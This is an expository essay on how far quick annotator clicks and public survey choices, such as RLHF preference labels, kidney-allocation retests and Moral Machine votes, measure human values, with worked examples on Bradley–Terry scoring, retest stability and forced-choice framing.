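# Quick, Low-Stakes Judgments as Evidence of Human Values in AI Training and Public Consultation

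## What human feedback is meant to measure

In machine learning, human feedback is information about what people want from an AI system. Developers gather it by asking people to judge the system's outputs. Most of these judgments are quick. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads two answers to the same prompt and clicks the one they think is better. Companies use large numbers of these choices to train chatbots, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers also ask the public quick questions about how AI systems should behave. In both settings, people later treat the responses as evidence of human values, and how far that is justified depends on what the responses measure.

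*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates a difference in style with two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Answer A sympathises, suggests doing one quick practice run and focusing on the one or two points that matter most, and then tells the user to rest. Answer B briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. If an annotator clicks A, that choice is recorded as a single label.

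### From a click to a training signal

The click becomes a row in a dataset, containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps. Annotators rank outputs. The designers combine the rankings where several people have judged the same output. They then fit a reward model, which can score any output, and fine-tune the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number.

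In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them without any annotator taking part, so clicks about a nervous speaker can change the replies someone gets while waiting for a medical result. RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers; RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to write down. AI models also supply some of the comparisons that people used to make, and the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest chatbots is not public.

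Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a judge prefers A. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. If the scores are equal, P is one half.

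If p is the share of people who choose A, the difference in scores is rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 73 out of 100 annotators click the sympathetic answer, the ratio is 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the score gap is its natural logarithm, about 1. A majority of 88% gives a gap of about 2, and 95% gives a gap of about 3.

Training reaches these values by small corrections. Each click for A widens the gap in proportion to 1 − p, where p is now the reward model's current probability for A, and each click for B narrows it in proportion to p. With 73 clicks for A and 27 for B, the corrections cancel when 73 × (1 − p) = 27 × p, which happens at p = 0.73. Real datasets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair, so the reward model has to estimate the share of votes for A from many similar pairs.

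### What the score leaves out

Two populations with very different preferences can produce the same score. In the first, half the people strongly prefer the sympathetic answer and half strongly prefer the brisk one, with personal score gaps of +3 and −3, so each person clicks their favourite about 95% of the time. In the second, nobody cares and everyone clicks at random. In both, each answer gets about half the clicks, so p is 0.5 and the overall gap is zero. A developer might want to offer the first population a choice of tone and leave the second alone, but can't tell the two apart from the score.

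*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that fitting one Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a ranking on which they agree. More comparisons from each person would help, because someone who picks A nineteen times in twenty has a stronger preference than someone who picks it eleven times in twenty. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many repeated comparisons from a single user would recover that user's utilities, up to a constant. But the users in pooled data are unlabeled and may each contribute only one comparison, so there is no way to tell them apart. Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't help either if the answer goes unused. Lambert reports that some early RLHF projects had annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a binary signal for the reward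 model.

The loss matters most when a small group has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see content other than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then benefits users by 1.2 units on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But users still vote four to one against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

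Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method behaves this way in general. When people's answers depend on something missing from the data, such as income, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders each option by its average chance of beating the others. Developers who use the method are therefore applying a voting rule without having decided to, and its ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit.

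People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different feature catches their attention in each pair. No set of scores can represent these preferences, since A would have to score higher than B and B higher than C, yet C higher than A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways real choices violate the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Whose judgment the click stands for

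Even a perfect summary of annotators' clicks would not explain why anyone should act on them. Coyne finds three reasons in the literature. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be providing evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is harmful or whether the community would find it offensive. Or they may have authority because they represent the people the system will affect.

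Two well-known projects of 2022 gave their annotators different jobs. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A click on the sympathetic answer would look the same in both datasets, but in OpenAI's it is an informed guess at what someone at OpenAI would have clicked, while in Anthropic's it reflects the annotator's own idea of help.

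In public value elicitation, the other setting in which people pool many small answers, it is natural to treat the answers as having authority. The organisers want to know what a population thinks an AI system should do. The best-known case is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group picks the written principles that a language model applies when it judges outputs, and the designers choose the group for its representativeness or another quality that gives it legitimacy.

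When annotators are extending the designers' views, an answer that departs from those views is a mistake, and the designers can check for such mistakes by comparing the annotators' answers with their own. Coyne argues that in a consultation of this kind, where respondents represent the public, there is no reason to expect them to agree, so a low rate of agreement is not a sign of bad data.

### Three things a click might show

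Whoever the annotator stands for, the click on the sympathetic answer could be evidence of three different things.

The click could show a momentary preference, meaning which answer the annotator liked better while looking at both. It is close to direct evidence of that preference, and little besides a misread line or a slip of the mouse can make it inaccurate.

Human feedback could be used to predict behaviour, such as which advice a person would follow the night before a real talk or which chatbot they would come back to. Testing those predictions requires observing what people later do outside the annotation task.

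Or it could express a considered judgment, one the person would still endorse given time, information and a chance to weigh reasons. Someone who has since given the talk, and knows how they spent the night before, may decide that the brisk answer would have done more good.

Evidence for one of these is evidence for another only under an extra assumption, which is often doubtful. Inferring the user's behaviour from what the annotator likes assumes that the same features influence both of them. But the annotator has no talk to give, and the user usually sees one answer rather than two. Lambert reports a related distinction from development economics between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). Annotators are asked for preferences, although people mostly face choices in everyday life.

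Inferring people's considered judgments from their behaviour assumes that they do what they would endorse on reflection. Many habits are counterexamples. For instance, someone who predictably scrolls through gossip every midnight may wish to stop. For the same reason, considered judgments can be poor predictors of behaviour. People sincerely ask for blunt criticism and then go back to whoever praises them.

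*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with higher stakes, in which a health assistant learns to say what patients rate as comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. The paper also lists signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time, survives rewording, predicts actual choices and fits with the person's related attitudes. These are good tests of whether a preference exists and forecasts behaviour, but the midnight scroller's preference could pass all of them. To count as a considered judgment, a preference must also be one the person has had the chance to reconsider.

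The right way to ask a question depends on how the answer will be used. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) included this principle in their proposed "building code" for preference measurement, which they said must account for whether the purpose is design or prediction.

### Whether there is a preference to find

All of this takes for granted that the annotator has some preference before the question arrives. A long line of research doubts it.

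Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive rounds, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Ordinary changes of mind could not easily explain this, because answers from the second round predicted the third round no better than answers from the first did. If opinions had drifted, the more recent answers should have been better predictors.

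The responses fitted a model in which one group never changes its answers and everyone else answers at random. If that held for the typical question, 6 people in 20 would have fixed views and the other 14 would answer at random, with 7 of them choosing the same side again by chance. The fit was almost perfect on the most abstract question, about government and private enterprise in fields like housing and electric power, and somewhat worse on the others. An answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question is now called a non-attitude.

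Researchers still disagree about how common non-attitudes are. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blamed unstable answers on measurement error in single survey questions, and argued that averaging many questions on one broad issue reveals much steadier views. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, accept neither non-attitudes nor measurement error as the main explanation. They repeated identical two-way questions within the same survey, and across 53 surveys an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. Improved wording made no clear difference. They attribute a large part of the instability to randomness in human choice itself, and cite decades of replicated survey findings as evidence that most people do have real preferences on major issues. I think Converse's concept still holds, but his estimate of how common non-attitudes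 are is in doubt, because a changed answer looks the same whether the person has no view or a weak one.

Other research holds that people do form preferences, but often only when asked. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed experiments in which two ways of asking that should have been equivalent gave systematically different answers. Someone may choose gamble A over gamble B and then name a higher price for B. This should not happen if people consult a stored ranking both when they choose and when they set prices. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if the order of the options depends on the procedure. Payne and colleagues compared measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the person asking helps to build the preferences they record.

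A constructed preference carries partial information about what an annotator values, while a non-attitude carries none. For example, an annotator who hesitates over the two answers may care about kindness and also about getting the speaker to bed, and click based on whichever comes to mind first. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on that choice as a weak preference.

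There is also a good case for trusting annotators' quick judgments. Annotators compare two answers on a screen, while Converse's respondents had to take positions on remote policy questions that many of them had never thought about. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data work so well. Anthropic's researchers similarly recommended RLHF for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The results support them. Before post-training, a large language model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" may supply the name and then continue with disconnected scraps of web text. Afterwards, it answers in two sentences. Preference training accounts for only part of this change, but it could hardly have become a standard stage of chatbot development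 if the judgments behind it were mostly noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede much of this. They think the usual reading of a click is reasonable when annotators agree on what they are judging, already have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their choice. Many comparisons between responses of clearly different quality plausibly meet these conditions. They doubt the reading for judgments about matters such as harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support. Even "helpful" is ambiguous, since one annotator may take it to mean informative, another supportive and a third practical. Each could judge consistently and still disagree with the others about the nervous speaker.

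The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Clicks are the strongest evidence when everything that makes one answer better is visible on the screen, as with a garbled sentence beside a clear one. They are weaker evidence when the better answer depends on whether a claim is true or advice works, and weaker still when it depends on a question of values that the annotator has never had to settle.

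### Random and systematic error

Developers and pollsters usually respond to worries about individual answers by collecting more of them. This reduces random error, which pushes some answers one way and some the other, but not systematic error, which pushes them all in the same direction.

Collecting more votes reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias that annotators share. Suppose two answers are equally good, so that an ideal vote would split evenly. With 100 votes, chance typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points; with 10,000, by about half a point. Now suppose annotators tend to favour the longer answer because it looks more helpful, a habit that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions, and that this adds 8 points to its share. With 100 votes, this bias is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000, the longer answer wins 58% to 42%, give or take a point,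 and the reward model learns to score it about 0.3 higher when the gap should be zero.

Random error also distorts the results. If half the annotators answer at random and the other half favour A by 73% to 27%, A's overall share is 61.5%, and the score gap falls from 1 to about 0.47. Collecting more votes does not correct this. A still beats B, but by less than it should, and a topic on which many people answer at random will seem to matter less than one on which few do. Some of the randomness may come from the decision process itself. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, noisy evidence builds up until it triggers a response.

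Asking people the same question twice exposes random error but can completely miss systematic error. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a survey question about abortion. This may produce many more pro-life answers, but if the word appears both times, people will contradict themselves no more often than before. Inconsistency is not always random, either. In one dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful, so their errors did not cancel out.

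What counts as error also depends on which of the three targets the developer has chosen. Suppose annotators click the sympathetic answer because its first line is soothing. A measure of momentary preference should record that choice. The choice helps forecast what users will do only if the same line soothes them too. If the developer wants to know what people would prefer on reflection, and most would decide that the brisk answer served them better, the same clicks contain a systematic error that adding annotators would not remove.

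## Whether people give the same answer twice

Asking people the same question again is the simplest way to see how much chance affects their answers. AI developers seldom do this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. The most detailed evidence comes from moral choices unrelated to chatbots, though a few researchers have now studied chatbot ratings too.

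### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each patient had five characteristics: years of life the transplant would add, number of elderly dependents, years already spent waiting, hours of work expected afterwards, and weight category. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients switching sides and the characteristics reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed everyone who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

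The researchers measured stability as the share of showings in which a person picked the patient they chose more often overall. Someone who picks Patient A in 8 of 10 showings is 80% stable. The measure can't fall below 50%, and a person who tossed a coin at each of 20 showings would score about 59% on average.

In Study Two, stability was 99.0% or higher on the three easy pairs, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three contested pairs. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Answers to this pair split 53% to 47%. Only one pair in Study One divided people as much as the researchers intended, and stability on it was 89.7%.

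Someone with a stability of 86% picks their favourite 86% of the time, so two of their answers to the same pair will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average rate across participants is lower because their stability varied a lot, from perfect to no better than a coin toss. Based on the reported means and spreads, two answers to the same contested pair would differ about 17% to 20% of the time, not far below the 23.0% of respondents who switched in Jenke and King's surveys.

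Two findings from Study Two count against misclicks or inattention as the explanation for inconsistent answers. After each choice, a window named the patient who was about to get the kidney and asked the participant to confirm or go back. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on contested pairs, where 12% to 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. Participants therefore confirmed most of these unusual answers when they could have changed them. The unusual answers also took longer, whereas carelessness should have made them faster. On all three contested pairs, the median time was 8 seconds for an answer that went against the person's usual choice and 6 seconds for one that matched it.

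Neither finding is conclusive. A window that appears after every choice is easy to dismiss out of habit, so the 2% probably undercounts slips. The slower answers may come partly from people who are slower and less settled in general, although a person's average time correlated only weakly with their stability in Study Two (−0.16) and not at all in Study One.

A better explanation is that the choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43 on contested pairs), and close choices also tend to take longer. The number of differences between patients mattered much less, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five characteristics and still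 got 99.0%.

Close pairs reveal the most about how someone trades years of life against years of waiting, but people's answers to them are the least repeatable. When one patient is better in almost every way, the answer reveals little about that trade-off. Some participants may have been indifferent between the patients in a close pair, in which case their values could be stable even if their answers changed.

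People were also less consistent across sessions than one might expect. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from the method, because even a simulated participant who always applied one fixed rule reached only 88.6% agreement. The comparison between people also makes individuals look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and were noisier.

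### Changing one's mind or wavering

A changed answer can be an improvement. Someone who has thought about a dilemma for a week may understand it better, and a developer who wants considered judgments should then use the new answer and discard the old one.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average. Again, answers to difficult pairs were less stable, and longer deliberation was associated with slightly less stable answers. This time the researchers estimated each person's weights from the pairs that did not repeat, whereas the earlier study had explained the repeated answers using weights estimated partly from those same answers. Two thirds of the people who passed the attention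 checks never completed a third session. Those who did were probably more diligent than most crowd workers, so the figures may understate how much people's answers vary.

Over the sessions, many of the steadier participants came to rely more on the characteristic that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have worked out what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the ones to use, or may have grown tired and started taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are better. The recorded choices would look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that a developer would need to ask people for their reasons.

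Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Six to eight days later they asked again, with the characters renamed. On average, 14% of participants switched sides of the scale on a given dilemma, ranging from 8% on one about an organ transplant to 20% on one about gas. The switches were large, averaging 3.6 points. Over half of participants (54%) switched sides on at least one dilemma, usually on only one or two.

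The researchers then asked a third time, reasoning that if people had changed their minds for a reason, the change should last. But the odds of switching between the second and third rounds were about five times higher for people who had switched between the first two. Only about 19% of the switches between the first two rounds came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. These reports are weak evidence, because people often don't know why they changed an answer. The repeated switching is stronger evidence, and it looks much more like wavering on a close call than like reflection.

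People do not seem to be much steadier about ordinary morality than about sacrificial dilemmas, even though the dilemmas are strange. In an earlier comparison, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found similar stability for the items on two general moral questionnaires.

### Ratings of chatbot answers and harmful requests

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets closer to AI training. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For each person, the researchers used software to find pairs of rated prompts that were similar in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

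Neither figure reliably measures how often people contradict themselves. For PRISM, an appendix applies the same similarity threshold but reports 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, so the true share could be a fifth or more than half. For PluriHarms, all 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator should score the two differently. By the paper's own coding, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs the annotator gave the more harmful request a clearly higher harm score.

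The other three pairs of prompts are better evidence, because the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. For these prompts, about 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One annotator scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

The errors on these pairs were partly random and partly systematic. On two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. On the two reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's scores in one direction. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have read one reactor request as more clearly malicious than the other.

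### What the inconsistent ratings mean

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. They sorted the 44 remaining cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
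| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a user's condemnation of people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

Developers should handle each category differently. They should train on genuine preferences and drop non-attitudes or give them less weight. Where people construct their preferences, developers should ask better questions. Where there are artifacts, they should repair the task or screen annotators.

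The 57% figure covers only the 44 sampled cases, all chosen because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show that 57% of all preference labels are non-attitudes. An annotator who gave the same greeting 80 every time would not be in the sample, and the paper doesn't report how many such annotators there were. The classification also depended heavily on the topic. The researchers counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference someone might have about it. They classified all 18 generic exchanges this way, but none of the four cases on value-laden topics. The greeting shows that people will put a number on something they probably don't care about, but it is poor evidence that they lack views about harm or politics.

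The annotator might even have had a consistent preference about the greeting. PRISM's scores come from whole conversations, and the researchers matched the prompt, reply and chatbot but not the other replies on the screen. Suppose the greeting appeared once next to a much warmer one and later next to several garbled replies. An annotator who used the scale to rank the replies on screen could reasonably give it 10 and then 100. The paper does not examine this possibility. If this explanation is right, the annotator's preferences are reliable even though the scores are still unreliable as absolute measures of quality.

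The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This part of the analysis defines inconsistency differently, without requiring anyone to rate a prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

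But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt 95 will have a low ratio, while one who gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for instructions will have a higher ratio, despite arguably being more careful.

The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The reported 18.6% fits the sum of these counts divided by about 150 prompts. If that is how it was calculated, removing the less consistent half flips only about 11% of verdicts. Panels of five will also disagree by chance on borderline prompts, and the paper gives no figure for randomly chosen halves, so it's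 unclear how many of the flips are related to consistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, which they read as a bias towards leniency. Random answers could produce some of this gap without any leniency, because numbers picked at random from 0 to 100 average 50. If careful annotators average 70, someone who answers at random two thirds of the time will average about 57, which is 13 points lower.

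That is a lot of random answering, however, and most annotators' scores varied less within themes than random selection would predict, so randomness probably doesn't explain everything. The ratio itself may explain part of the rest, since an annotator who scores nearly every harmful request close to 100 will have both a high average and little variation within a theme.

### Noise, inattention and the authors' replies

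One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that developers can already deal with inconsistent answers, for example by using a reward model that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives erratic annotators less weight. The researchers agree that such models are available, but reply convincingly that a non-attitude and a constructed preference would show up as the same low reliability, even though they call for different remedies. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency, which ordinary noise models handle badly, but this argument depends on how strong the evidence for that lean is.

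Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and vary with the wording and type of content. However, passing a check only shows that someone was attentive at that moment, and the researchers themselves attribute some of the PRISM cases to annotators who hadn't read the reply. The kidney studies provide better evidence against inattention because they recorded how long people took to answer and let them take their answers back. But people may take rating a chatbot less seriously than choosing between two patients, so these studies can't rule out inattention in chatbot ratings.

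Screening out inconsistent annotators in advance looks difficult, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency would improve reward models.

### Strong and slight preferences

People may be more likely to choose the same answer again if they strongly preferred it the first time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest that closely resembles the comparisons used in chatbot training. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. They could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

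Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. When they had called one reply much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called one slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%).

Chance agreement here is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because participants could also answer "about the same" on the second occasion, which counted as a failure to agree. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who chose at random and declared ties that often would pick the side they originally chose about 41% of the time. The agreement rate for slight preferences was 58.6%, so even these seem to contain some information.

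The difference between strong and slight preferences is much less certain. A gap of 15 percentage points could easily arise by chance with so few comparisons, and the answers come from only ten people. The gap does fit the kidney results, in which close choices were the least stable, and it led the researchers to test their reward model only on strong preferences. A developer can't do this with a dataset that records only which reply won.

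### Stable answers can still be wrong

A retest can miss a systematic error completely, as Jenke and King's example of the word "baby" illustrates. In the kidney studies, a participant who always denied the kidney to the heavier patient out of prejudice would be 100% stable. Annotators who always click the longer reply, or always interpret "helpful" in their own way, would also pass every retest.

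Selecting annotators for consistency could make the data worse. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took more characteristics into account gave less stable answers. Keeping only the most consistent participants would therefore favor people who decide by one or two simple rules over those who weigh more characteristics. Repeated questions can help identify people who answer at random, but answering them consistently is not evidence of good judgment.

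How much instability matters depends on what the answers are for. If they are a record of momentary preferences, two conflicting clicks can both be accurate, because the person may have liked a different reply each time. If the aim is prediction, instability limits accuracy. When someone chooses their favourite patient 86% of the time and nothing reveals when they will choose another, even the best possible model of that person will be right about only 86% of their answers. If the aim is to find considered judgments, an answer that changes without a reason is a bad candidate, though a steady answer may not be a considered judgment either, as with the midnight scroller.

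Two stable answers can also contradict each other. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found reversals like those Slovic reviewed: which of two actions people ranked as more moral depended on how they were asked. If each way of asking gave the same result every time, people would repeat both rankings on a retest, even though the two can't both be right.

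## How the options and layout shape the answer

The options on a screen limit what people can express. Someone who thinks a self-driving car should ignore whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman cannot say so if the only choices are to save the man or save the woman. This problem is at the centre of a dispute about the Moral Machine, one of the largest collections of quick moral choices.

### The Moral Machine

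*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website between June 2016 and December 2017. They came from 233 countries and territories, and the site eventually offered ten languages.

Each dilemma involves a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Two pictures show what happens if it stays on course and what happens if it swerves, with skull icons marking the people who would die. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. The site asks "What should the self-driving car do?" and the visitor clicks one of the two outcomes. The site has no button for having no preference. A written description appears only if the visitor asks for it.

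A session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of six features: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. One is entirely random. The software also varies three features in every dilemma: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. About 26 million combinations are possible, so hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice, and the data can't show how often people would make the same choice if asked again.

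Visitors chose to take part, some presumably attracted by the game-like format. Most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of American visitors to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. Only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. Reweighting can't fully correct for self-selection, though, because it assumes, for example, that the older women who visited the site think like the older women who didn't.

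### How conjoint analysis weighs each feature

When two outcomes differ in several ways, a single click doesn't show which difference mattered. Conjoint analysis works this out from many choices between randomly varied options. For each feature, the researchers calculate how often people spared groups with it and subtract how often they spared groups with the opposite feature.

Suppose visitors judge 200 dilemmas in which a car will kill either a child or an elderly person. The child survives if the car stays on course in half of them, and if it swerves in the other half.

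| | Chose to save the child | Chose to save the elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course saves the child | 78 | 22 |
| Swerving saves the child | 72 | 28 |

Visitors saved the child 150 times (75%) and the elderly person 50 times (25%), so the effect of being young is 0.50. In the same choices, they stayed on course 106 times (78 + 28, or 53%) and swerved 94 times (47%), so the effect of staying is 0.06. Staying would save the child in half the cases and the elderly person in the other half, so a dislike of swerving can't be mistaken for a preference for the young.

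The real effects were 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for staying on course. Since every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, an effect of 0.49 means that visitors saved the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The strongest preferences were for people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to save people crossing legally over those crossing illegally, executives over homeless people, athletes over overweight people, and women over men.

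Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster that included Latin America. Across the whole sample, personal characteristics such as income, religion and politics made little difference, and none reversed a preference.

An average effect doesn't show how many people hold a preference. If every visitor saved the younger group about three times in four, the effect would be about 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always saved the young and the other 51% ignored age, saving the younger group half the time by chance. There can therefore be a strong average preference for the young even when most people think age should not matter.

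The size of an effect also depends on which pairs the designers include. If half of the age dilemmas had set two groups of the same age against each other, visitors to those dilemmas would have saved one young group and killed another, so the young would have survived half the time. Averaged over all the age dilemmas, the effect of youth would have fallen to about 0.25. Awad and colleagues expected that adding such pairs would halve five of the nine effects, even though visitors' views would not have changed.

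### Offering equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. Each question compared two groups that differed in one feature, such as gender or number of people. About half the participants, selected at random, had to choose which group the car should kill to save the other. The rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. Of those who had to choose a group, 87.7% saved women over men. On the same question, 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was also their most common answer to every other question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

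A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced-choice answers would score saving women about 2 points above saving men, even though hardly anyone wanted the car to consider gender. When most people slightly prefer the same option, a forced choice can produce a large majority for it.

In their second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to mention killing, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

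In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. But this was another forced choice, and neither option suited people who wanted to put children first while ignoring wealth and gender.

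In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the equal-treatment option in the first study. The other two options mentioned killing, while this one mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that it could just as accurately have read "the self-driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When the second study used less favourable wording, support for the equal-treatment option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the two studies recruited people differently.

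Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have decided on other grounds, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions had done so, they reasoned, the effect of age would have been close to zero. But nearly everyone would have to ignore age for that to happen, since an effect of 0.49 can occur even when half of visitors ignore it. Bigman and Gray's results also suggest that people who favour equal treatment don't always answer impartially when they have to choose. Almost everyone who was offered equal treatment of men and women chose it, so most of the people who weren't offered it would probably have chosen it too. Yet 87.7% of the people who weren't offered it saved women.

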